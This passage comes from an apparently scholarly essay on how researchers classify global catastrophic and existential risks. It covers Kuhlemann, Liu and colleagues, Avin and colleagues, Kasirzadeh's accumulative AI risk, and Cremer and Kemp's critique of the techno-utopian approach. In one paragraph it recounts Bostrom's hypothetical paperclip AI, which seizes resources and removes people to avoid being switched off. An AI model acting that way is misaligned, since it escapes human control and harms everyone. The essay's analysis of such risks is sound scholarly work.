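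Kuhlemann says in a recorded talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people downplay or relabel the unsexy ones. She blames this on the complexity of unsexy problems, the way they creep up on people, and a failure of imagination that she attributes to hubris.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, add a literary explanation. In the old flood myths, an outside force sends a single disaster, and one man survives because he knew it was coming. Beard and Hobson hear echoes of this plot in modern talk of indifferent machines and island refuges. A slow process that nobody intended makes a worse story. This explanation is plausible, but they have no evidence that researchers choose their topics this way. Bostrom, to whom one might expect this criticism to apply, gave the same warning when he wrote about "good-story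 bias".

### Lost futures and living people

Kuhlemann also questions whether existential risks are much more pressing than other global catastrophic risks. She contrasts a "futurist" perspective, based on the future value that a catastrophe would destroy, with a "normative" one, based on the harm to living people.

In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster that kills 80% of them, and from which the survivors fully recover, causes 6.4 billion deaths, while one that kills everyone causes 8 billion. On the normative perspective, extinction is therefore worse by a quarter. If the lesser disaster is twice as likely, it causes more deaths in expectation and should probably take priority.

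From the futurist perspective, extinction also prevents every later life. Using the low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, extinction means the loss of about 1.6 million times as many lives as the lesser disaster. No realistic difference in likelihood between the two would offset that.

The gap futurists see between extinction and a lesser disaster depends heavily on the assumption that survivors recover. If the lesser disaster has a 1% chance of leading to extinction later, the expected loss is 10¹⁴ future lives, and extinction is only a hundred times worse. A person who cares only about the far future therefore has good reason to study wars and famines too.

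Taken strictly, Kuhlemann's normative perspective counts only people who are alive now, but a catastrophe that builds up over a century mostly harms people who are not yet born. The perspective has to include at least the next few generations to support her concern with slow risks. Her label "normative" is also a little unfair, since deciding to count future lives is as much a moral judgement as deciding to leave them out.

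### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Kuhlemann's two columns contain whole risks. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the anthology version of their 2018 paper, take each risk apart. They write it as a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" distinguishes hazards from vulnerabilities and exposures. It states that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", while exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake (hazard) threatens a town only if the town has buildings or institutions that one could bring down (vulnerability) and stands in an earthquake zone (exposure).

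"Governing Boring Apocalypses" criticizes researchers for concentrating on hazards large enough to destroy humanity on their own. A much smaller hazard might be enough if society is fragile, an outcome the paper calls a "boring apocalypse". If policymakers dealt with pandemics and nuclear war and then relaxed, humanity could still succumb to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later.

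Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about:

- **Ontological** vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the body's need for regular food, water and air.
- **Passive** ones exist because nobody has acted. The world has no programme to deflect asteroids, for example, although they say that the technology exists.
- **Active** ones result from things people do badly or carelessly, such as planting the same few staple crops everywhere.
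- **Intentional** ones are there on purpose. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning from fallible systems, because it values readiness and deterrence above some degree of safety.

Liu and colleagues sort exposure in a similar way, and point out that people often choose it. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe. People stay in such places because of their history, culture or work. Liu and colleagues do not blame them, but conclude that societies often decide on grounds other than survival.

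Cooke warns readers not to put numbers into formulas of this kind, which only list the components of a risk. His own list adds people's capacity to cope and their responses. Multiplying the components is still misleading, because it implies that there is no risk without a hazard. Liu and colleagues do hold that even a fragile society collapses only after some outside shock, but Cooke thinks that a closely connected system can collapse through its own behaviour, as when falling demand destroys jobs, which lowers demand again. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, 2025) likewise traces much catastrophic risk to hazards and vulnerabilities that arise inside the global system. In that case, it is much harder to separate what kills us from how we die.

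Liu and colleagues do not themselves distinguish consistently between hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. They describe AI as a technology that poses existential hazards, but they also list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI as an indirect exposure. They give supervolcanoes as an example of exposure, though an eruption is clearly a hazard.

### Systems, spread and failure

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies risks by which critical system breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disrupting it past some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to food supply and healthcare.

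Damage can spread on the wind, in ocean currents or through human networks such as air travel. It spreads faster if its cause copies itself, as viruses, computer worms and some ideas do. Individuals can fail, for instance by thinking only of the short term, and so can institutions and cooperation between states. Avin and colleagues give the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

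A large volcanic eruption that ends in famine shows how the two schemes differ. Suppose a volcano throws out 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash, the size Avin and colleagues give for a super-eruption, and particles in the air dim the sun for several years. Harvests fail, and governments cannot agree on how to share the remaining food.

| Stage | Liu and colleagues | Avin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
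| The volcano erupts | Hazard | The threat itself, outside the three components |
| Nobody had a warning system | Passive vulnerability | Failure of prevention |
| Particles travel around the world | Exposure, from living on Earth | Spread through the air |
| Less sunlight reaches the crops | Ontological vulnerability, since people must eat | Critical systems: sunlight and food |
| Farmers have no crops or methods that work in the dark | Passive vulnerability, from lack of public investment | Failure of mitigation |
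| Governments do not share food | Passive vulnerability, from weak global institutions | Failure of cooperation between states |

The scheme from Liu and colleagues is better at showing where responsibility lies. Nobody is to blame for needing to eat, but governments could have funded research into other sources of food. Avin and colleagues' scheme makes it easier to see what different disasters have in common. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all starve people by blocking sunlight, so a way to produce food without it would help against all three. Avin and colleagues accept that this alone does not make such food a better investment than nuclear disarmament, since cost, effectiveness and probability also matter.

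Avin and colleagues place eight scenarios, including an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI, in a grid of critical systems and ways of spreading. They leave out human failures because including them would split every scenario into many smaller ones. This omission is a loss, because human failures are what policymakers can most easily change, and different failures call for different policies. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal disease calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

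Beard and Hobson summarise a study by Mani, Tzachor and Cole, who plotted active volcanoes alongside the bottlenecks of world manufacturing and transport. The study found that a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could cause global harm. The danger in that case comes mostly from the exposure of those bottlenecks, so a list of the world's biggest volcanoes would not show it.

The eruption also doesn't fit neatly into either of Kuhlemann's columns. It begins as a "sexy" risk, since it is sudden and volcanologists study it, but the famine that follows is slower, involves farming, trade and politics, and depends heavily on how people behave.

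### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar division within a single technology in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She thinks most discussion of existential risk from AI assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by an artificial superintelligence. Her example is Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes resources to make more of them, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off.

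Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society over time, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates this with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The scenario takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices are everywhere. So much false material is in circulation that rational public debate is almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the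 economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. None of this is yet an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe then unfolds in six steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services for billions of people.
3. Financial markets, which AI trading had already made unstable, collapse.
4. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
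5. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications grow into serious ones.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to compare the MISTER scenario with the paperclip case. In the paperclip case, one machine causes all the damage, reaches every part of society and grows more powerful with each step. In MISTER, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage in their own area, and the damage adds up because the areas depend on one another.

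Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative hypothesis will bring researchers concerned with existential risk closer to those who study the harms of present-day AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, has said that his concerns differ from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies present-day harms, and that hers are not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. But sudden and cumulative risks would need different policies. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, alongside a network of bodies that watch for damage building up in particular sectors, as financial regulators do.

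Liu and colleagues had already proposed part of this idea, writing that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could together weaken international cooperation so badly that humanity could no longer deal with its other risks. Kasirzadeh added a definition and a detailed account of the causal pathway.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than earlier civilisations, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Covid-19 is an odd example, because societies recovered from it. The scenario would be an existential catastrophe, as the field defines it, only if survivors were unable to rebuild, and it ends before showing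 whether they could. She allows for a weaker version of her view, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which the scenario supports much better.

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. She replies that the world is that complicated, and that researchers should build monitoring systems and computer simulations to find the warning signs. That is a reasonable research programme, but until someone builds and tests such a model, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any course of events, including one in which societies absorb each shock and carry on.

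"Decisive" can also mean either sudden or final. Kasirzadeh cites Ord as a supporter of the decisive view because he described an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", but he seems to mean that the loss of humanity's potential is final. A final loss can have slow causes, and the moment in MISTER when recovery becomes impossible would be decisive in that sense. Bostrom's "whimpers" are also gradual by definition. Kasirzadeh notes that not everyone who writes about AI and existential risk holds the decisive view, and she names several who do not. She criticizes a common storyline about superintelligence and describes it fairly, but the existence of that storyline does not show that there is a group of people who reject slow causes.

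### Objections to the division

Kuhlemann's three features allow eight combinations, but her two columns cover only two of them, and several of the most-discussed risks fit neither column. AI destroys humanity quickly in the paperclip story and slowly in MISTER, although MISTER also depends on a sudden technological attack. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could be a gradual response to a gradual problem, but stopping it could cause a sudden disaster.

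Engineered pandemics are just as hard to place, because a sudden technological attack can depend on gradual social problems. Cooke imagines terrorists whose motives grow out of climate change, inequality and social division, which AI-driven misinformation has made worse. They steal the means to make several deadly pathogens and release them at airports, and everyone dies, largely because dysfunctional governments respond too late. He asks whether that was "extinction from synthetic biology".

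The same difficulty arises with the sources that Liu and colleagues cite on the collapse of civilisations. They say that past collapses were "boring", meaning slow and complicated, but they also rely on the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that civilisations can look stable for a long time and then fall quite suddenly. These claims are consistent if the causes build up slowly and the fall is quick. "Sudden" and "gradual" would then describe two stages of one catastrophe, and a researcher could study either stage without belonging to a different school.

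Effective altruists also explain the study of sexy risks differently from Kuhlemann. They say that they chose AI because it is neglected and tractable. Roger Pielke, in *Catastrophes of the 21st Century*, offers some support for the claim about neglect. For a talk in 2015, he compared the number of papers published on climate change with the numbers on asteroid impacts, global pandemics, supervolcanoes and the discovery of extraterrestrial life. He suggests that academics' lack of attention to pandemics may have been one reason American presidents gave pandemics so little attention before Covid-19.

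Kuhlemann says that people neglect unsexy risks, while effective altruists say that they neglect sexy ones. Both can be right if they mean different people. Climate change gets plenty of attention from scientists but may still get too little from researchers who specialise in extinction. Unsexy risks are messy and hard to study, which Kuhlemann treats as a source of bias and an effective altruist might treat as a sign of low tractability. Watching what researchers do as a subject fills up could help distinguish the two explanations, since people who follow neglectedness should start to leave and people who are there because it is exciting should stay. AI is the obvious test because far more people work on its risks now than when effective altruists first took them up.

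Cooke's version of the complaint is about method. He writes that leading effective altruist authors pay little attention to anything beyond hazards, and that the lists of interests at the movement's conferences consist entirely of hazards. He concedes that an absence is hard to cite, and his evidence for the claim about authors is a survey that had not yet been published. There are clear exceptions, such as the 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, which also covers response and resilience. The complaint is probably fair as a description of emphasis, but longtermism does not require that emphasis.

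Kuhlemann's choice of overpopulation as the leading unsexy risk is the most contested part of her argument. She calls it the most pervasive global catastrophic risk. Other researchers offer some support for a weaker claim. Avin and colleagues say that natural pandemics and ecosystem collapse have become more likely as the population and its demand for resources have grown. Liu and colleagues list social norms that favour large families among their vulnerabilities.

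But pressure on the environment depends on how much each person consumes and how they produce it, as well as on the number of people. The rate of population growth has also fallen by more than half since the 1960s, so a risk that depends on continued growth looks less certain than it once did. A total utilitarian would add that more people are a good thing as long as their lives go well. Beard and Torres describe two early books that warned about population growth, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, as "dripping with racial prejudice". A reader can reject Kuhlemann's view of overpopulation and still keep her typology, with climate change as the main example of an unsexy risk.

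## The techno-utopian approach, and whether it exists

Kuhlemann explained the field's choice of topics by a taste for sudden, technological disasters, while Cremer and Kemp explain it by the field's moral values. *Democratising Risk* argues that one cluster of ideas, which they call the techno-utopian approach (TUA), has shaped the field's definitions, methods and advice from the start. When the paper came out in December 2021, Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER, two of the field's best-known centres. A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

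### Three pillars and three claims

The TUA rests mainly on three pillars, according to Cremer and Kemp: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They state it more precisely in three claims:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous amounts of value, as utilitarians measure it, particularly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling.
2. Failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe.
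3. People have an overwhelming moral duty to secure that value by avoiding an existential catastrophe, including through exceptional actions.

The claims do not match the pillars one to one. Claim 1 combines transhumanism with utilitarianism. Claim 2 is a definition, and none of the pillars implies it. A person could accept all three pillars and still use "existential risk" only for extinction and another term for permanent stagnation. Claim 3 goes beyond strong longtermism, which puts the far future first but leaves open whether that priority justifies breaking ordinary rules.

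Cremer and Kemp call the pillars coherent, complementary and mutually reinforcing. Transhumanism holds that future lives could be far better than any today, and total utilitarianism adds up the value of all lives, regardless of where or when they occur. Including digital minds makes the total vast. The highest figure Cremer and Kemp cite, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is 10⁵⁸ simulated lives, compared with the low estimate of 10¹⁶ lives if humanity stays on Earth. Under strong longtermism, securing this future takes priority, since almost any present sacrifice looks small beside its total value.

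Ideas can reinforce one another without requiring one another. Cremer and Kemp, for example, described themselves in the comments on their Effective Altruism Forum post as longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind". They also said they agreed with some facets of all three pillars.

One commenter there doubted that the pillars make much practical difference. The commenter described someone who has no interest in posthumans, wants 8 billion unmodified people to live happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and gives future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. The commenter thought this person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

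The arithmetic partly supports the commenter. If people live for 80 years, 100,000 years is 1,250 generations of 8 billion, or 10¹³ lives. If each counts for 1% of a present life, together they count for as much as 10¹¹ present lives, more than twelve times the world's population. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth about 100,000 lives, enough to justify a good deal of research. But Bostrom's reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth only about a billionth of one life. The pillars therefore matter much more to the case for tiny reductions in risk than to the case for ordinary ones.

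### The comparison with capitalism

Cremer and Kemp defend their use of an ideal type by comparing the TUA with capitalism. In a footnote, they describe an ideal type as a "Platonic ideal" that abstracts the essential features of a phenomenon.

That is an odd gloss, because the sociologist Max Weber, who made the term famous, meant a deliberately one-sided picture that a researcher builds to measure how far real cases depart from it. A Platonic ideal is the true form of a thing, and real cases are imperfect copies. The choice between these meanings affects how one reads a book that contains one of the three pillars. In Weber's sense, the book's large departure from the type is a finding, whereas a Platonist would see the book as a flawed copy of something whose essence the reader already knows.

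The comparison with capitalism has another weakness. Historians can point to non-capitalist economies, such as the Soviet Union's, and the contrast gives the word "capitalism" much of its meaning. Cremer and Kemp say they will not compare the TUA with alternatives, and that the field appears to have no coherent one. The nearest candidates are the schemes of Liu and colleagues and of Avin and colleagues, which Cremer and Kemp say offer no new definition of existential risk. Without a contrast, it is hard to tell a school of thought within the field from the field as a whole. By Cremer and Kemp's account, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who read an early draft, asked for such a comparison. They found this request hard to reconcile with his advice to concentrate on a single section.

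Cremer and Kemp do not say how many of the features a text must have to count as techno-utopian. They write that the most widely read publications incorporate "a significant number", and add in a footnote that their criticisms apply to whichever elements a given publication relies on. This is a fair rule, but it means that the criticisms do not depend on the category. For example, anyone who objects to multiplying astronomical values by tiny probabilities can object to any publication that does it, whether or not the publication is techno-utopian.

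They cite nine works for the three claims, six of them by Bostrom. Only his 2013 paper is cited for all three. On this evidence, the TUA is close to a description of Bostrom's own views, and how well it describes others depends on how much they agree with him.

### What changed in 2024

The revision kept the pillars, the claims and most of the wording. The clearest difference is that a list of highlights replaces the abstract. In the 2021 abstract, Cremer and Kemp called the TUA's moral worldview "non-representative". The highlights add that it is "languorously undemocratic" and aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

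Cremer and Kemp also rewrote their account of "existential ethics", the study of the ethics of different forms of society. In 2021 it was mainly about which futures are better and how they relate to human potential. The 2024 version explicitly includes how people should structure societies in the present. They also changed what this study would help to define, from "an existential risk" to "what the field currently calls an existential risk".

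The chapter's citation counts still date from 10 May 2021 and its grant totals from 1 December 2021, so it does not measure whether the field became more varied after the 2023 statement on pluralism.

### Evidence that the approach dominates

In May 2021, Google Scholar showed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined and 24 for the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, a ratio of about 44 to 1. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and the obvious problem is that Bostrom's papers are older. They had been out for about 19 and 8 years, and the 2018 paper for about three. Per paper per year, the counts are roughly 39 and 8, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

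Scholars still cite Bostrom's papers five times as often as one particular alternative, but that does not show that they agree with him. *Democratising Risk* itself cites both. To measure agreement, someone would have to read a sample of the 1,046 texts and check how each one uses the citation.

Cremer and Kemp also say that the TUA characterises almost every text on existential risk with a significant public profile. They name four books: *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in 2022, after the 2021 version of their paper had already classified it. But they list six popular books about the field's subject in a footnote, and three of those are not among the four: Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Cremer and Kemp do not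 show that these three are techno-utopian, and if they are not, "almost every" is too strong.

Cremer and Kemp also find the TUA among funders. They say that Holden Karnofsky, whom they identify as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoes it in his "Most Important Century" essays. By their count, the organisation had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received about 59% of this total, which fits their picture of a field preoccupied with advanced technology. But a donor can fund pandemic preparedness without having a posthuman future in mind, and Cremer and Kemp note that some of the AI grants are unrelated to existential risk.

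Money from similar sources also supported the TUA's critics. Cremer's institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's institute. Showing that funders keep the TUA dominant would require comparing the proposals they accepted with those they rejected.

One reader on the forum agreed with Cremer and Kemp that most authors in the field endorse some version of the cluster, and blamed a lack of diversity, but thought that most modern work on longtermism does not *rely* on it. Most researchers could easily believe in the TUA even if few of their papers depend on it. For example, a biologist may look forward to a galaxy full of digital minds and still write a paper on detecting new pathogens in which digital minds play no part.

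### Evidence that it is unrepresentative

Cremer and Kemp argue that most people alive do not share the TUA. They accept that this does not make it false, but think it risky to rely on one unusual view when so much is uncertain.

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians are only some of the utilitarians, who are only some of the consequentialists, so the share who hold the second pillar should be smaller still. This inference holds if total utilitarianism is a theory of right action, as Cremer and Kemp define it. But someone could think that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being and also that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and that person might not identify with consequentialism. Philosophers are also unrepresentative of people in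 general, and nearly a quarter is a respectable share for one theory in a profession with several rival ones.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence on transhumanism is a 2007 survey with 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. About 90% of the respondents were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. The survey describes people who join a transhumanist association, but many people who would never join one might like to live to 150. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. The survey also covers a different group from existential risk researchers, and it was 14 years old when the first version of their paper came out.

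Findings on the moral standing of future people are mixed. Caviola and colleagues found support for adding people to the world in some contexts. Schubert and colleagues found that ordinary people's intuitions sometimes overlap with experts' arguments, though this depended heavily on the framing of the questions.

Cremer and Kemp conclude that a vision combining three uncommon positions is probably rare. People who hold all three must be rare, but a looser standard would count many more. If one person in five held each view, independently of the others, 0.8% of people would hold all three, about 10% would hold at least two, and about 49% would hold at least one. Cremer and Kemp require all three views when they assess the public, which makes the TUA look very rare, but they use a looser standard for popular books, which makes it look very common. The field is probably still far more techno-utopian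 than the public, but measuring the difference would require applying the same standard to both.

### *The Precipice* as a test case

Ord's book is the most useful of the four for testing whether the techno-utopian approach exists, because his definition of existential risk mentions neither posthumans nor technological maturity.

Ord's *The Precipice* openly supports longtermism, but less clearly the strong version. Cremer and Kemp describe Ord as more moderate than Bostrom and willing to spend some resources on catastrophes that raise existential risk only indirectly. The book avoids making its case depend on total utilitarianism, and Cremer and Kemp credit Ord with reasons that other moral theories could accept, such as the virtues of a civilisation and obligations between generations. Transhumanism appears in the last chapter, as part of a hopeful vision of humanity spreading into space,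 but not in the definition of existential risk. Ord wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where existential risk is at a minimum, and then to hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential consists of.

So in the book Ord states one pillar in some form, admires another and leaves out the third. Cremer and Kemp include the book anyway, because they think it is neutral in the abstract but techno-utopian in practice. They cite the last chapter as part of their evidence. They also point out that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and say he does not explain why. They write that someone who valued virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent.

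One commenter on the forum called a future of permanent collapse abhorrent because its child and infant mortality rate would be 48.6%. Another replied that this is tolerable under some moral codes and not others, which was Cremer and Kemp's point. That may be so, but a parent who is not a techno-utopian could also object to so many children dying. Fear of a permanent collapse is therefore poor evidence that an author takes the techno-utopian approach.

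Ord's remarks on giving up technology are better evidence. Cremer and Kemp quote him on "desired dystopias", futures that people choose because ideology or manipulation has corrupted their judgement. One of his examples is a world that completely renounces further technological progress. This brings him closer to Bostrom than his three categories of catastrophe suggest, and casts doubt on whether he would accept the fair, static world Cremer and Kemp imagine.

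But Ord's stated objection to stopping is that natural risks would then destroy humanity. Cremer and Kemp cite his best guess that natural extinction risk is between 0 and 0.05% per century. At the upper end, a species would last 200,000 years on average and would have almost no chance of lasting a billion. Someone who wanted only ordinary human lives could worry about that. Cremer and Kemp reply that humanity might protect itself with the technology it has, or develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing other technologies. They may be right, and they have to assume so when they describe a static world that lasts a billion years. This part of the dispute is about engineering, and a reader can take Ord's side without accepting any of the three pillars.

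Cremer and Kemp also argue that neutral definitions can hide values. They think Bostrom's definition is more transparent, because readers can see its transhumanism and reject it, while an abstract definition may contain moral assumptions that even its author has not noticed. Definitions do sometimes hide values in this way, but the argument is dangerous as a rule for classifying texts. If a book that states the pillars is techno-utopian, and a book that omits them is techno-utopian underneath, then every book on the subject counts as techno-utopian. Cremer and Kemp rightly avoid this problem by citing particular passages. These show that Ord is enthusiastic about a high-technology future, but not that his case for preventing catastrophes needs one.

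### The dispute over publication

In the post that announced the paper, Cremer and Kemp described how effective altruists had received it. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers said that the techno-utopian approach (TUA) did not exist, and that if it did, it certainly did not dominate. According to the post, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders aligned with the TUA. They were often senior scholars, who said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether these fears were justified, and that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the work.

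The reviewers' fear of people "aligned with the TUA" does not prove that they privately believed the TUA exists, because that phrase is the authors' own. A scholar can worry about annoying a donor by criticising the donor's friends without having an opinion on whether they all share a philosophy. The post also names no reviewer and quotes no message, so outsiders cannot tell what "tried to prevent" involved, and at least one commenter asked.

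Several funders replied publicly under the post. MacAskill said that it pained him to hear of their experience, and offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grant-maker wrote that such criticism would not count against Cremer and Kemp or their institutions. A third person said that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds was interested in paying for critiques. They deserve credit for replying where anyone could hold them to their word. But the reviewers feared what funders might do privately, and a public promise is weak evidence about that. One anonymous commenter still expected that open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant from the movement's organisations.

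A commenter called Rubi found the description of the TUA accurate but the paper poorly argued. Rubi thought the paper took on too much at once and often asserted claims against the TUA, with a citation or two, instead of arguing for them. The main example was differential technological development, the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that its advantage over outright bans was unclear. Rubi asked whether any of their 20 or more reviewers had been able to explain the advantage to them.

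The authors replied that arguments for the policy existed but peer-reviewed evidence was lacking, and that they had meant the paper to list open questions, much like a research agenda. They also saw a tension between calling a paper polemical and complaining that it did not criticise its target enough. Rubi disagreed, saying the paper was polemical because it had not checked whether the questions were really unanswered. Rubi's argument is stronger on this point, but Rubi's opening concession is more useful for judging the typology, since it came from a reader with no wish to help the authors. It is still only one reader's opinion, and it conflicts with that of the reviewers who denied that the approach existed.

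It later came out that Torres, who co-wrote the history of the three waves, had worked on an early draft. In the forum thread, Cremer said that Torres and Kemp had begun it and that she was invited to join in December 2020. She wanted to start a critical discussion within effective altruism, but thought Torres already wanted to turn others against it, and they decided to part ways. She called the published version an entirely different paper. One commenter called it deceptive not to have disclosed Torres's involvement. Torres later helped to coin another typology, TESCREAL. The waves, the TUA and TESCREAL all come from a small circle of people who had read or worked on one another's drafts, so agreement among the three does not count as three independent observations.

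### Whether an ideal type can be refuted

An ideal type is unnecessary if a simpler label sorts texts equally well, even though a single counterexample cannot refute it. The obvious candidate is "longtermist". If every text in the TUA is longtermist, and the other two pillars don't help a reader better predict what a text will recommend, there is no reason to add them.

A footnote in the 2021 version contains a prediction that could separate the two labels. Cremer and Kemp observe that scholars of existential risk are often willing to stop or delay dangerous biological research, but seldom AI. One explanation is that bans are more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp say they have not seen a convincing argument for this. They suggest instead that techno-utopians want AI because it is central to the future they hope for, while gain-of-function experiments, which can make pathogens more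 dangerous in order to study them, are not.

The observation may be too sweeping. One commenter on the forum had regularly seen proposals in the community to stop or regulate AI development, and another asked whether any of them were public. The explanation can be tested, though. Two readers could score a sample of longtermist texts separately for transhumanism and total utilitarianism, without knowing who wrote them, and then record what each text recommends. If the transhumanist texts opposed limits on AI more often than the others, while both groups accepted limits on gain-of-function work, the extra pillars would help predict a text's recommendations better than the label "longtermist" alone. If both groups made the same recommendations, the feasibility of bans would be the more likely explanation, and the reviewers who saw no distinct approach would have a much stronger case.

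## Charges against the techno-utopian approach, and the replies

The criticisms that make up most of *Democratising Risk* can be sound even if the techno-utopian approach is not a distinct school. Cremer and Kemp object to the field's definitions, its line between existential and lesser catastrophes, its attitude to technology, the emergency measures it might justify, and the small number of people who make its decisions.

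### Hidden values and the Long Reflection

Ord responds to disagreement about humanity's potential by proposing to postpone the debate until humanity has reached existential security. The debate would then take place in a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion. The plan appeals because people with very different ideals could work together in the meantime.

The techno-utopian plan is to reach existential security first and define humanity's potential afterwards. Cremer and Kemp think this is circular, because nobody can list the threats to that potential without some idea of what it is, and without the list nobody can tell when humanity has reached existential security.

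The critics themselves give the best reply. Almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would rule out many futures that different people consider good. People can also agree that extinction is bad while disagreeing about why. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

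This reply works for extinction and most sudden disasters, but much less well for dystopias. An atheist might see a permanent world theocracy as a prison, while a believer might see it as the goal of history. Keeping every option open doesn't settle such disagreements, because Ord presumably wants to preserve only the worthwhile options, and people need values to say which those are. Safety measures also close off some futures. A worldwide ban on genetic enhancement would protect one person's ideal of equality but end another's hope of becoming posthuman. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is when Ord writes that a place of safety would give us time to think.

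The circularity is therefore real but more limited than they suggest. Humanity can protect itself from extinction before it agrees on what to do with its future, but it cannot put off deciding whether a world government, or an end to some line of research, would make it safer or deprive it of something precious.

Critics also complain that the definitions leave out the thresholds a risk assessor would need. "Drastic destruction" of potential could mean a loss of 30% or 90%, and the definitions do not specify how probable a disaster must be, or how likely to be permanent, before it counts. The criticism is fair, but the omission is easy to fix, and some definitions of global catastrophic risk already include a threshold.

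### Four separate studies

Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the field's work into four studies:

- **Extinction ethics** is the study of how good or bad human extinction would be, and why.
- **Existential ethics** is the study of the ethics of different forms of society, now and in the far future.
- The study of **catastrophic risks** covers what causes global catastrophes and how probable they are.
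- The study of **extinction risks** covers everything that adds to the probability of human extinction, including global catastrophes.

The ethical studies are mostly philosophy, and the studies of risk are mostly science. For an engineered pandemic, an epidemiologist could estimate how many people would die, and another researcher could assess whether the survivors could carry on. Neither would have to wait for philosophers to agree on whether the loss of future generations makes extinction worse. The division would also help prevent the common mistake of equating existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction.

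The separation cannot be complete, and Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. A bigger problem is that the scheme has no obvious place for a permanent dystopia that kills few people. Philosophers working on existential ethics could explain what would be wrong with it, but neither study of risk covers how likely it is. The gap is odd because entrenched authoritarianism is one of the outcomes Cremer and Kemp fear most.

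### The line between existential and catastrophic risk

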